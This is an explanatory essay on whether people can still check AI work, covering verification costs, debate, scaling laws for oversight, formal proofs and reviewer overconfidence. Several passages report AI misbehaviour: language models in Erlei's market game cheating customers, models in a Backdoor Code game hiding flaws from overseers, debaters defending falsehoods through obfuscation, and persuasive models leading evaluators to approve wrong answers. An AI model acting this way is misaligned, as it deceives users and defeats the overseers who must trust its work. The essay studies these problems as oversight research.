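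| Level | Human oversight | Workforce capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People accept AI output without systematic review | Expertise is concentrating in senior staff, and the supply of juniors is weakening |
| 2 | People step in after problems appear | The organisation acknowledges the risk to skills but does not address it |
| 3 | People review output at set points before anyone acts on it | The organisation tracks skills and provides some training |
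| 4 | People monitor the AI and step in only for exceptions | The organisation redesigns roles and trains people to check AI work |
| 5 | People set goals and limits, and the AI works with little supervision | The organisation continually renews expertise and makes new roles permanent |

Bosch and colleagues found that level 3 was standard for oversight. For workforce capability, they put most organisations at level 1 or 2 and none above level 3. The few at level 3 include a bank that monitors skill loss and a government body that is creating "AI trainer" roles. Most of these organisations therefore rely on people to review AI output but do little to maintain the skills that reviewing requires.

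The placements are the interpretation of the researchers, who devised the scales after the interviews. The practitioners therefore did not rate their own organisations, and the study did not test how well anyone reviewed. Several of the upper levels describe where interviewees thought practice should go. Bosch and colleagues stress that a higher level is not necessarily better. On the oversight scale, a higher level means less routine human review, which may suit a tool that drafts meeting notes but not one that steers a car.

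The health check sets no minimum on either scale. Bosch and colleagues' main hypothesis is that risk grows when an organisation gives AI more authority than its testing, data controls, technical containment and human oversight can support. They treat workforce capability as context for comparing authority with these safeguards. Lin and colleagues' account implies that workforce capability should be part of the comparison, because human oversight depends on it.

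## The view that checking has become too costly

A company may employ people who understand the work well and still not pay them to check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) focus on this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which presents a theoretical model of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can act with broad autonomy across many tasks. They argue that AI lowers the cost of producing work much faster than the cost of verifying it, so AI can cheaply do a growing amount of work that costs more to check than anyone is willing to pay. They call the difference between what AI can do cheaply and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap".

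### What determines the cost of checking

In the model, the cost of verifying a task is:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the reviewer's wage, S is the reviewer's stock of experience, and t is the feedback delay, which is the time it takes for events to show whether the work was right. The delay is a fraction of a second when a computer rejects faulty code, and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. The verification budget is the most that the user of the work will pay to check it.

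Suppose an AI system writes a delivery schedule whose faults would take a 40-hour week to appear, and the company will pay at most $800 to check it. The cost of checking is the checker's hourly wage times 40, divided by their experience score. A new manager who earns $30 an hour and scores 1 would cost $1,200, while a veteran who earns $90 an hour and scores 6 would cost $600, so the company asks the veteran. If demand for veterans then raises their wage to $150 an hour, the cost rises to $1,000 and the company uses the schedule unchecked. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease", in which experts' wages rise faster than their efficiency.

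The formula includes all 40 hours in the cost of checking, although the veteran might need only one to read the schedule. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that a reviewer remains responsible until any errors have had time to appear. That reasoning fits an insurer or investor who guarantees the result, but the formula overstates the cost of an employee who reads the schedule and moves on.

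A company could also refuse to use work that it can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use it anyway, because the companies keep the savings while part of the harm falls on other people. They call cases where AI is cheap but checking is unaffordable the "Runaway Risk Zone".

They also expect experience to become scarcer. In the simplest version of the model, people gain experience from hands-on work and practice, and lose it at a constant rate. If AI takes over half the hands-on work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves. If wages stay the same, the cost of checking then doubles. Experts may also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data for the next AI system.

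### One reviewer and 900 items

The formula covers one task at a time, but reviewers can also run out of time because there are too many items to check. A reviewer who has 30 hours a week and needs 20 minutes per item can check 90 items. If an AI system raises output to 900 items a week, the reviewer can either check a tenth of them properly or spend two minutes on each.

Suppose 45 of the 900 items are defective and a 20-minute review catches 80% of defective items. A random tenth contains 4.5 defective items on average, and the reviewer would catch 3.6 of them. Two-minute reviews of all 900 items would catch more if they caught over 8% of the defective ones. If they caught 20%, they would find nine, but they would also reject about 43 sound items if they wrongly flagged 5% of those. If finding a defect requires reading a source document for ten minutes, two-minute reviews may catch none.

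The company could hire nine more reviewers. At $60 an hour, each check costs $20, and checking all 900 items costs $18,000 a week. One item in 20 is defective and a check catches 80% of defects, so each check has a 4% chance of catching a defect. It pays for itself only if a defect would cost the company more than $500.

Now suppose each defect does $5,000 of damage, of which the company pays $300. A $20 check prevents $200 of damage on average but saves the company only $12, so the company won't pay for it. Work can therefore go unchecked even when checking would prevent far more damage than it costs.

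Better AI also weakens the case for checking. If 1% of items are defective, a check pays for itself only when a defect would cost the company more than $2,500. Checking less may then be sensible, since there is less damage to prevent, but the company still ignores damage it doesn't pay for.

### Which tasks need the most human effort

Some AI work needs hardly any human attention. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of decisions and classifies it by novelty and verifiability. Novelty is the share of decisions on which the AI cannot predict what the person wants. Verifiability is the degree to which a machine can check the result automatically. Liang illustrates the effect of both with a formula:

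human effort per decision = n(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

The first term is the work of telling the AI what to do, which shrinks when the AI can test and correct its own attempts. The second is the work of checking by hand, and the third is basic coordination. The table applies the formula to tasks of 1,000 decisions, with novelty (n) at 0.1 or 0.8 and verifiability (v) at 0 or 1. One unit is the effort of specifying one decision.

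| Task | Novelty | Verifiability | What the person does | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bug fix | Low | High | Very little | 40 |
| Standard report | Low | Low | Reviews the output | 170 |
| New algorithm with a set of tests | High | High | Explains what is wanted and lets the AI correct itself | 180 |
| Product strategy | High | Low | Specifies and reviews throughout | 870 |

Liang's main conclusion is that better AI reduces human effort, but a task twice as large still needs about twice the effort. Liang makes an exception for work that AI can handle completely, and includes routine bug fixes in it. Strictly, the exception applies only when a task has zero novelty. Bug fixes have a small amount of novelty in the table, so doubling the size of one also doubles the effort.

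The figures depend heavily on the assumption that checking a decision takes only a twentieth as much effort as specifying it. If the two took equal effort, the standard report would need 1,120 units, about six times as many as the new algorithm. Dull work that nobody can check automatically would then take more effort than original work with good tests.

Liang also disagrees with Catalini and colleagues about what a good check can achieve. Catalini and colleagues hold that people can safely use work if they can verify the result, even if they could never spell out how to produce it. Liang replies that even with a perfect check, people still have to decide what they want. For example, someone might ask an AI system to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The revenue is easy to check, but the owner may object after learning that the app is legally doubtful or will collapse after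 six months. An easy check may therefore cover only the requirements the owner thought of in advance.

More reliable AI can also greatly reduce the number of checks. If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To keep the chance of an error-free run between checks at 80% or more, a person has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the interval rises to 223 steps. The effort still grows with the length of the task, but a tenfold fall in errors lets a person supervise roughly ten times as much work. Liang accepts that an agent that learned during a task could need even less help, and considers this the most likely way for the model to fail.

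### When buyers cannot judge quality even after use

Economists distinguish goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. People can judge a chair before they buy it and a restaurant meal once they have eaten it. With a credence good, they may not be able to judge even afterwards. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair may never learn whether it needed the new gearbox.

*AI as a Credence Good* (2026) applies the idea to AI services. Users can see the price and speed of a service, but often can't tell how reliable it is, even after using it. Someone who drafts a will with a chatbot may die before anyone finds a mistake in it. Other AI output, such as a cake recipe, is easier to judge because the user can tell if the cake is inedible.

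If AI output is a credence good, competition may not reward quality. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studies this with a market game. Each customer is equally likely to have a large or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. Solving it is worth 10 to the customer. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds.

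If experts care only about money and no rule restrains them, theory predicts they will always supply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Competition pushes the price down to 3, but customers with large problems still pay for a treatment that doesn't work. On average a customer gains 2 and an expert gains 1, which together is half the total gain of 6 that honest treatment would create.

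Human experts in Erlei's experiments did better than this prediction, partly because many behaved honestly and customers trusted them. Language models acting as experts consistently tried to cheat customers, but did so less when Erlei gave them objectives that included other people's welfare. In markets with human experts, making the experts liable for solving the customer's problem improved results, but letting customers see which treatment they had received did not. The game lasted one round, so experts had no reputation to protect. AI companies do, but reputation restrains them less if customers cannot recognise bad work.

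Unlike a dishonest mechanic, who knows whether the gearbox was faulty, an AI company usually doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong. It may still know how often its system makes mistakes. *AI as a Credence Good* models companies that can pay to certify this reliability, and finds that the market can settle on low-quality AI even when better AI exists. This happens because only some users understand the certificate, so too few will pay extra for quality.

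### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen what they submit. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could produce papers, and moderators had to restrain only those who went well above it. AI has removed that limit, and arXiv introduced the new rule as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

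arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. The latest month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the work of writing a paper used to filter out some bad ones before review. Writing a plausible paper took expertise and time, which discouraged careless authors. AI has weakened this filter, but reviewers still have to work out whether the evidence supports the claims. Ma adds that people have to repeat this work for every paper, so the system works only while the total effort of checking stays within their combined capacity.

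arXiv's limit protects moderators' time without regard to quality. An author with three sound papers has to hold one back, while an author with two poor ones can submit both. As 闻乐 (2026) explains for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, a rejected paper still counts towards the limit because moderators have already spent time on it. Avasthi objects that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record. The limit is also easy to get around, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out, because it applies to the person who submits and co-authors can take turns.

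SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for roughly three months from November 2025, partly to reduce its moderators' workload, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

These cases are good evidence that reviewers can run out of time, but weaker evidence that they have lost the ability to judge, because neither archive has reported how many bad papers its moderators miss. arXiv's moderators also don't check whether a paper's conclusions are correct, which would take far longer.

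### Whether sampling, tests and liability solve the problem

Sampling works better than the example of the overloaded reviewer may suggest. A reviewer who carefully checks a random 90 of the 900 items has about a 98% chance of catching at least one of the 45 defective ones, and can send the whole batch back. If only nine items are defective, the chance falls to about 53%. The sample needed to detect a given defect rate barely depends on batch size, so a batch of 90,000 items takes about as much checking as a batch of 900. This counts against Liang's assumption that useful checking must grow in proportion to output.

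Checking a random sample lets reviewers estimate the overall quality of a batch, but it leaves most defects in place. That may be acceptable for product descriptions in an online shop. If one item in the batch could cause a death, a reviewer who checks a random tenth of the items and spots 80% of the defects in them has only an 8% chance of catching it.

Automatic tests can check for the defects they cover with almost no effort, and software can check some mathematical proofs line by line. If tests could settle 80% of the 900 items, the other 180 would still need 60 hours of review, twice the time the reviewer has, and they would tend to be the hardest ones. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a machine can perform as part of the automated work, which leaves people with whatever nobody has learned to measure.

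Authors can also make their work easier to check. Ma proposes that they publish a "blueprint" with each paper, linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer could then examine one link without reconstructing the whole argument. The author does the extra work once, and every later reader benefits. So far, the proposal exists only as a prototype.

Companies may also use one AI system to check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. If 5% of items are defective, an independent checker that catches 80% of defects leaves 1% defective. If the checker cannot detect half of the defects and catches 80% of the rest, it leaves 3%. The check still helps, unless people stop reviewing because they believe only 1% of items are defective.

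Liability increases the verification budget without making checks cheaper. If the company in the earlier example had to pay the full $5,000 for each defect, a $20 check would save it $200 on average, and it would hire the reviewers. Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to sell guarantees on the results of AI work and pay when it fails.

But a customer has to notice a defect before claiming compensation, and buyers of credence goods often can't. Erlei notes that liability rules are poorly enforced in real markets of this kind. In May, Cole (2026) reported a one-year arXiv ban for researchers who submit "AI slop" (careless AI-generated work). This penalty is hard to enforce for a similar reason, since somebody has to find the bad paper first and arXiv's moderators are already short of time. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes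 a commentator who doubts that arXiv can enforce its rules at scale.

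## The view that tools can extend human judgement

People seldom have to check AI work unaided. They can look things up, run software on the work, or ask a second AI system to find faults in it. Optimists about oversight argue that such tools can let people supervise systems that outperform them. They note that checking an answer, like the eigenvector in Osano's example, is often easier than finding it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave this in 2022 as one of the main reasons for optimism.

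An easy check usually covers only part of an answer. A traveller who asks an AI system for the cheapest one-stop route from Leeds to Lisbon can confirm in a minute that the route has one stop and arrives on the right day. Confirming that it is the cheapest would mean searching the other routes, which is the job the traveller gave the AI. A fare-comparison site can do that search in seconds. Optimists hope to build similar tools for law, medicine, software and research, which would lower the verification cost that worries Catalini and colleagues. Researchers call the methods they are developing for this purpose scalable oversight.

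### Teams of a person and a model

A method for supervising work that nobody can judge is hard to test, because nobody can tell whether the supervisor was right. The researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested using tasks that experts can still judge, a design called "sandwiching" because the AI model does the task better than the ordinary people who supervise it but worse than experts. These supervisors work with the model to get the best answers they can, without help from the experts. The researchers then grade those answers against the experts' own.

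In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of whether tools can extend human judgement. Participants answered exam questions from specialist subjects, and questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. They could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong, and could, for example, ask it to explain an answer and look for contradictions in what it wrote. People with the assistant did better than people without it and scored roughly ten percentage points higher than the model alone, but experts still did better.

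Most experiments have been less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was more accurate alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who know more than the AI can often tell when to overrule it. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The people judging reviews changed more of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse, a net loss of four correct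 answers per 100 reviews.

The hotel-review team was 69% accurate, compared with 55% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. The AI therefore improves accuracy if the law requires a person to decide, but adding a person reduces it if the AI would otherwise act alone. Scalable oversight is mainly about the second case, in which the AI is the stronger partner.

However, the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that most of the experiments predate today's language models and that many used simple classifiers, which sort items into categories. They also report widely varying results (an I² of 97.7%, meaning almost all the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance). A classifier that labels a review "fake" gives a person little to examine, whereas Bowman's participants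 could question their assistant.

People can also make an AI critic's reports more accurate by removing false alarms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to critique AI-written code. Teams of a person and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with the model finding most of them, but the teams reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

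### Debate between models

A single adviser can mislead a judge who can't check the advice. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, for instance, approved more wrong answers after training had made the model's arguments more convincing. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed instead having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. They hoped that defending a falsehood would be harder than exposing one. The judge would then only need to recognise a flaw once the other side had pointed it out.

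Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debates worked as follows:

1. The researchers took a question about a long story, with one right answer and one wrong one.
2. They gave the story to two copies of a language model and told each copy to defend a different answer.
3. The copies argued for three rounds and could quote the story. Software marked which quotations really appeared in it.
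4. A judge who had not seen the story read the arguments and chose an answer.

Human judges who read a debate chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, up from 48%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the opposite of Wen's result with a single adviser.

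These judges lacked the story, and a quotation could give them the part they needed. It is less clear that debate helps a judge who has all the information but does not understand it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, with only AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the debaters and judge had the same information, the comparison with an unaided judge gave mixed results.

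Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. More recently, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many already had firm views (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). People who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than people who heard only one adviser.

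A debater can also win by making a false argument too complicated to refute. It might defend a wrong total with a 200-step calculation containing an error that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the total is wrong but be unable to show the judge the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One debater breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each of them is to be true. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates. The theorem is about idealised debaters, and many real arguments may not meet this condition.

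### How success falls as the gap widens

If AI systems keep improving and people do not, it is important to know how quickly oversight fails as the overseer falls behind. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that speed using games between AI models of different strengths. In the Backdoor Code game, for example, one model hides a flaw in a program and another tries to find it.

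The researchers measured strength with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. A player who is d points stronger than an opponent has an expected score of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

At a gap of 400 points, this is 10/11, or about 91%. Engels and colleagues measured how each model's skill at overseeing, or at evading oversight, changed with its general ability, rather than assuming that a general advantage of 400 points would carry over unchanged to every game. That skill stays flat while a model is too weak to play, then climbs, then levels off once the model has mastered the game.

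They then considered a chain of overseers, in which people trust a weak model, use it to check a slightly stronger one, and use that to check a stronger one still. They estimated that, with a gap of 400 points between the bottom and the top of the chain, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in a wargame. The estimated rates were lower for larger gaps.

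A chain of overseers divides one large gap in ability into several small ones, but each link adds a chance of failure. If four links each hold 85% of the time, all four hold together only 52% of the time. No people took part in the games, and the models were trying to defeat the overseer, whereas most defective AI work is just mistaken. The figures are therefore better evidence that success depends heavily on the task than of how often a human reviewer would fail.

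### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs mechanically, can let people accept mathematical arguments they could never follow. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small core program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The check is the same whether the author is a professor, a student or an AI system.

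AI companies used Lean in November 2026 for VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, or matrix. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger matrices, the formulas for the determinant and the permanent have many more terms but still differ only in their signs. A computer can find the determinant of a 100 × 100 matrix in about a million steps, because the minus signs allow shortcuts. The best known method for the permanent takes roughly 2^n steps for an n × n matrix, or about 10^30 steps for a matrix of the same size.

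Valiant conjectured that no good shortcut exists. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the claim is about circuits that start from the matrix entries and constants and use only addition and multiplication. The number of operations that such a circuit needs for the permanent must eventually exceed n², n³ and every other fixed power of n. Anthropic's model Claude proved that it is at least:

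exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c (log n)^(1/3))

where c is a positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing as n grows, so the expression overtakes every fixed power. OpenAI published a different proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but also enough to settle the conjecture.

Claude's paper runs to 70 pages and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's proof has about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Lean had checked every step before any mathematician had worked through the whole argument. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading that proof at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

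People can know that the theorem is true without reading those lines, but someone still has to read the theorem itself and the definitions it uses. 新智元 notes that an author could have left out an assumption or changed a definition, and that Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one described in the paper.

For example, an author might mistakenly define a circuit as something that can add but not multiply. Such a circuit could not produce a product like ad, so it is easy to prove that it cannot compute the permanent. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would have almost no bearing on Valiant's conjecture.

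Lean would catch a different mistake. In some number systems 1 + 1 = 0, so adding a number is the same as subtracting it, and the permanent equals the determinant. The conjecture about the permanent excludes these systems. If an author forgot to exclude them, the formal statement would be false, and Lean would reject every attempted proof. The person therefore has to catch statements that are true but do not mean what the author intended. This requires a mathematician who knows what Valiant meant by a circuit, but it takes far less time than following the proof.

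The same division of labour works for some software. A programmer can ask an AI system to write a sorting program and prove that its output is always in order. But a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the programmer has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that formal verification guarantees that a system meets its specification, but someone still has to establish that the specification matches what people authorised the system to do.

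Most work is harder to specify than sorting. A hospital can write a formal rule that a prescription must not exceed a maximum dose, but it cannot formally define what makes a treatment plan wise.

### A solved problem that people do not yet understand

Accepting a theorem is also different from understanding why it holds, as the mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Thurston argued that the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was.

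The difference is practical as well as philosophical. A mathematician who understands a proof can tell which other problems the method might solve, which verifying the proof in Lean does not show. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur described the VP ≠ VNP work as a powerful tool for studying how hard problems are, but said that people still need to find out how widely it applies.

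Even specialists can find the proofs hard to read. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the unique games paper impossible to read without AI help and called one of its main constructions "alien craziness", as quoted by Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

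Moshkovitz got some of that help. When asked what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, an OpenAI model assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. Optimists can reasonably point out that AI may help people understand proofs as well as produce them. But someone who relies on such an explanation has to judge whether it is accurate, because Lean has checked only the proof.

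### What a judge cannot tell apart

Debates and proof assistants help by giving people something they can judge. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) gives a mathematical account of why this matters. The theory applies to any judge, human or AI, and assumes that a judge's response to something depends only on what the judge perceives of it.

Let s be an item that someone might have to judge, and P(s) what the judge perceives when shown it. Two items s and t belong to the same cell if P(s) = P(t), meaning the judge cannot tell them apart. Every item falls into exactly one cell, and the cells together form the judge's partition. A judge who can make finer distinctions has more and smaller cells.

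Mahran's basic lemma is that a judge must give the same verdict on every item in a cell. The verdict depends only on what the judge perceives, so it has the form g(P(s)) for some rule g. If s and t are in the same cell, then P(s) = P(t), so g(P(s)) = g(P(t)).

Consider a café owner who needs a coffee supplier to promise "best endeavours" to deliver by 6 am. The draft contract might contain either of these clauses:

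- The supplier shall use best endeavours to deliver by 6 am.
- The supplier shall use reasonable endeavours to deliver by 6 am.

English courts generally treat the first clause as the more demanding promise. The owner reads only an AI-written summary, which for both clauses is "The supplier will try to deliver by 6 am". The owner can't tell the clauses apart from this summary, so has to accept both or reject both. Accepting both lets the weak clause through, and rejecting both loses the good one. Tossing a coin would not help, because the owner would reject each clause half the time, making the hit rate equal to the false-alarm rate and d′ zero. More time with the summary would not help either.

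A tool that highlights the words "reasonable endeavours" would help a person tell the two clauses apart. In Mahran's terms, the person and tool together have a finer partition than the person alone, with the two clauses in different cells. A debater who quoted the clause would have the same effect, which may be why debate works best when the judge does not have the text.

People must see the difference to judge it correctly, but seeing it is not enough. An owner who reads the full contract can see that "best" and "reasonable" are different words without knowing that the difference matters. Likewise, the shop owner can tell every sentence of the tax treaty apart without knowing which are right. The theory sets an upper limit on how well a person can judge, but does not predict how close they will come to it.

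### Why different reviewers can see more than one

Mahran's theory also describes when adding a reviewer helps. Two reviewers together can tell two items apart if either reviewer can do so alone. The resulting set of cells is the "join" of their partitions.

Suppose that the delivery time can also vary. The café's lawyer reads a list of the supplier's legal duties with the times left out, and the kitchen manager reads a delivery timetable with the legal wording left out. Each of them can sort the four possible clauses into only two groups:

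| Promise | Delivery time | What the lawyer sees | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best endeavours | 6 am | Strong duty | Early |
| Reasonable endeavours | 6 am | Weak duty | Early |
| Best endeavours | 9 am | Strong duty | Late |
| Reasonable endeavours | 9 am | Weak duty | Late |

No two rows have the same pair of entries in the last two columns, so the lawyer and the manager can identify the clause if they compare notes. A second lawyer with the same list would add nothing. Mahran proves that, in general, a new reviewer increases what a group can distinguish only if they can tell apart at least one pair of items that nobody else in the group could.

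Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reviewers who share the same information. An AI system can invent a reference that looks complete, with authors, a journal and a year. The citing paper does not show whether the work exists, so ten reviewers who read only that paper can judge this no better than one, but a reviewer who searches the literature can find out. Li and colleagues report that in early 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist.

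A second reviewer with the same knowledge can be useful, because people miss things they are capable of seeing. If one reviewer misses 20% of defects through random lapses of attention, a second who independently misses 20% raises the share caught from 80% to 96%. But if the first misses them for lack of knowledge, a second who lacks the same knowledge leaves the share at 80%. Whether to add a similar reviewer or a different kind of specialist therefore depends on why the first one misses defects.

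### Judging research that nobody can verify

Tools are hardest to build where even experts disagree about what good work looks like, as in AI safety research. Some researchers hope to automate much of this research, which would require a person or an AI system to tell promising ideas from poor ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models do this.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

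AI models then predicted which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred. Guessing would give 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%, based on comparing the chosen researcher's preferences with scores from the two researchers who were not in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

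The models had some identifiable weaknesses. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

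Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored close to chance. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be off by ten points, so the test is a poor way to rank models. But the results suggest that skill at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, has not made models good at predicting what researchers value.

The 77% also overstates how consistent experts usually are, because it covers only pairs on which one researcher had a strong and confident preference. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among researchers who said they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread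 a proposal, which discussion could fix, but others were about whether a technique would work, which nobody could settle without doing the research.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores, but it would not show whether the researchers were right, because the test measures agreement with their preferences and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed. A model that disagreed with the researchers because it had better judgement would also score badly.

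## Whether people notice that they can no longer judge

Tools for checking AI work help only people who decide to use them. A café owner who realises that a summary may hide something can ask for the contract, and a shop owner who knows that a tax treaty is beyond them can pay a lawyer. Someone who wrongly believes they have understood will do neither. This is why Lin and colleagues include "boundary awareness" in their minimum requirements for overseers. A company that skips checks because they cost too much knows that the work is unchecked, but a reviewer who has lost the ability to judge the work may wrongly believe that they have checked it.

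### Feeling careful and catching the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three senses of careful oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully reviewers think they evaluated the work. Behavioural oversight is the checking they visibly did, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. An editor who reads an AI-written report twice and feels sure of it scores well on perceived and behavioural oversight, but the oversight was not effective if the report still contains a wrong figure.

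To measure all three, the researchers gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks each. For each task, participants asked a coding agent to write a function. They could then read, edit and test the code, which had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

The researchers controlled the agent's code so that it was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect. In the last two, it failed the checks and included a comment pointing out the problem. Participants met each kind of code once in a first round of three tasks, saw how their solutions had done, and then met each kind again in a second round.

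The programmers fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). After each task, they rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to 34 of the 43 solutions in which they had missed a silent defect (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second), so it was a poor guide to whether the code worked.

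Confidence also stayed much the same from one task to another, although some defects were far harder to find:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance lists | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
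| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Less experienced programmers fixed fewer defects but were not correspondingly less confident. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups are very small.

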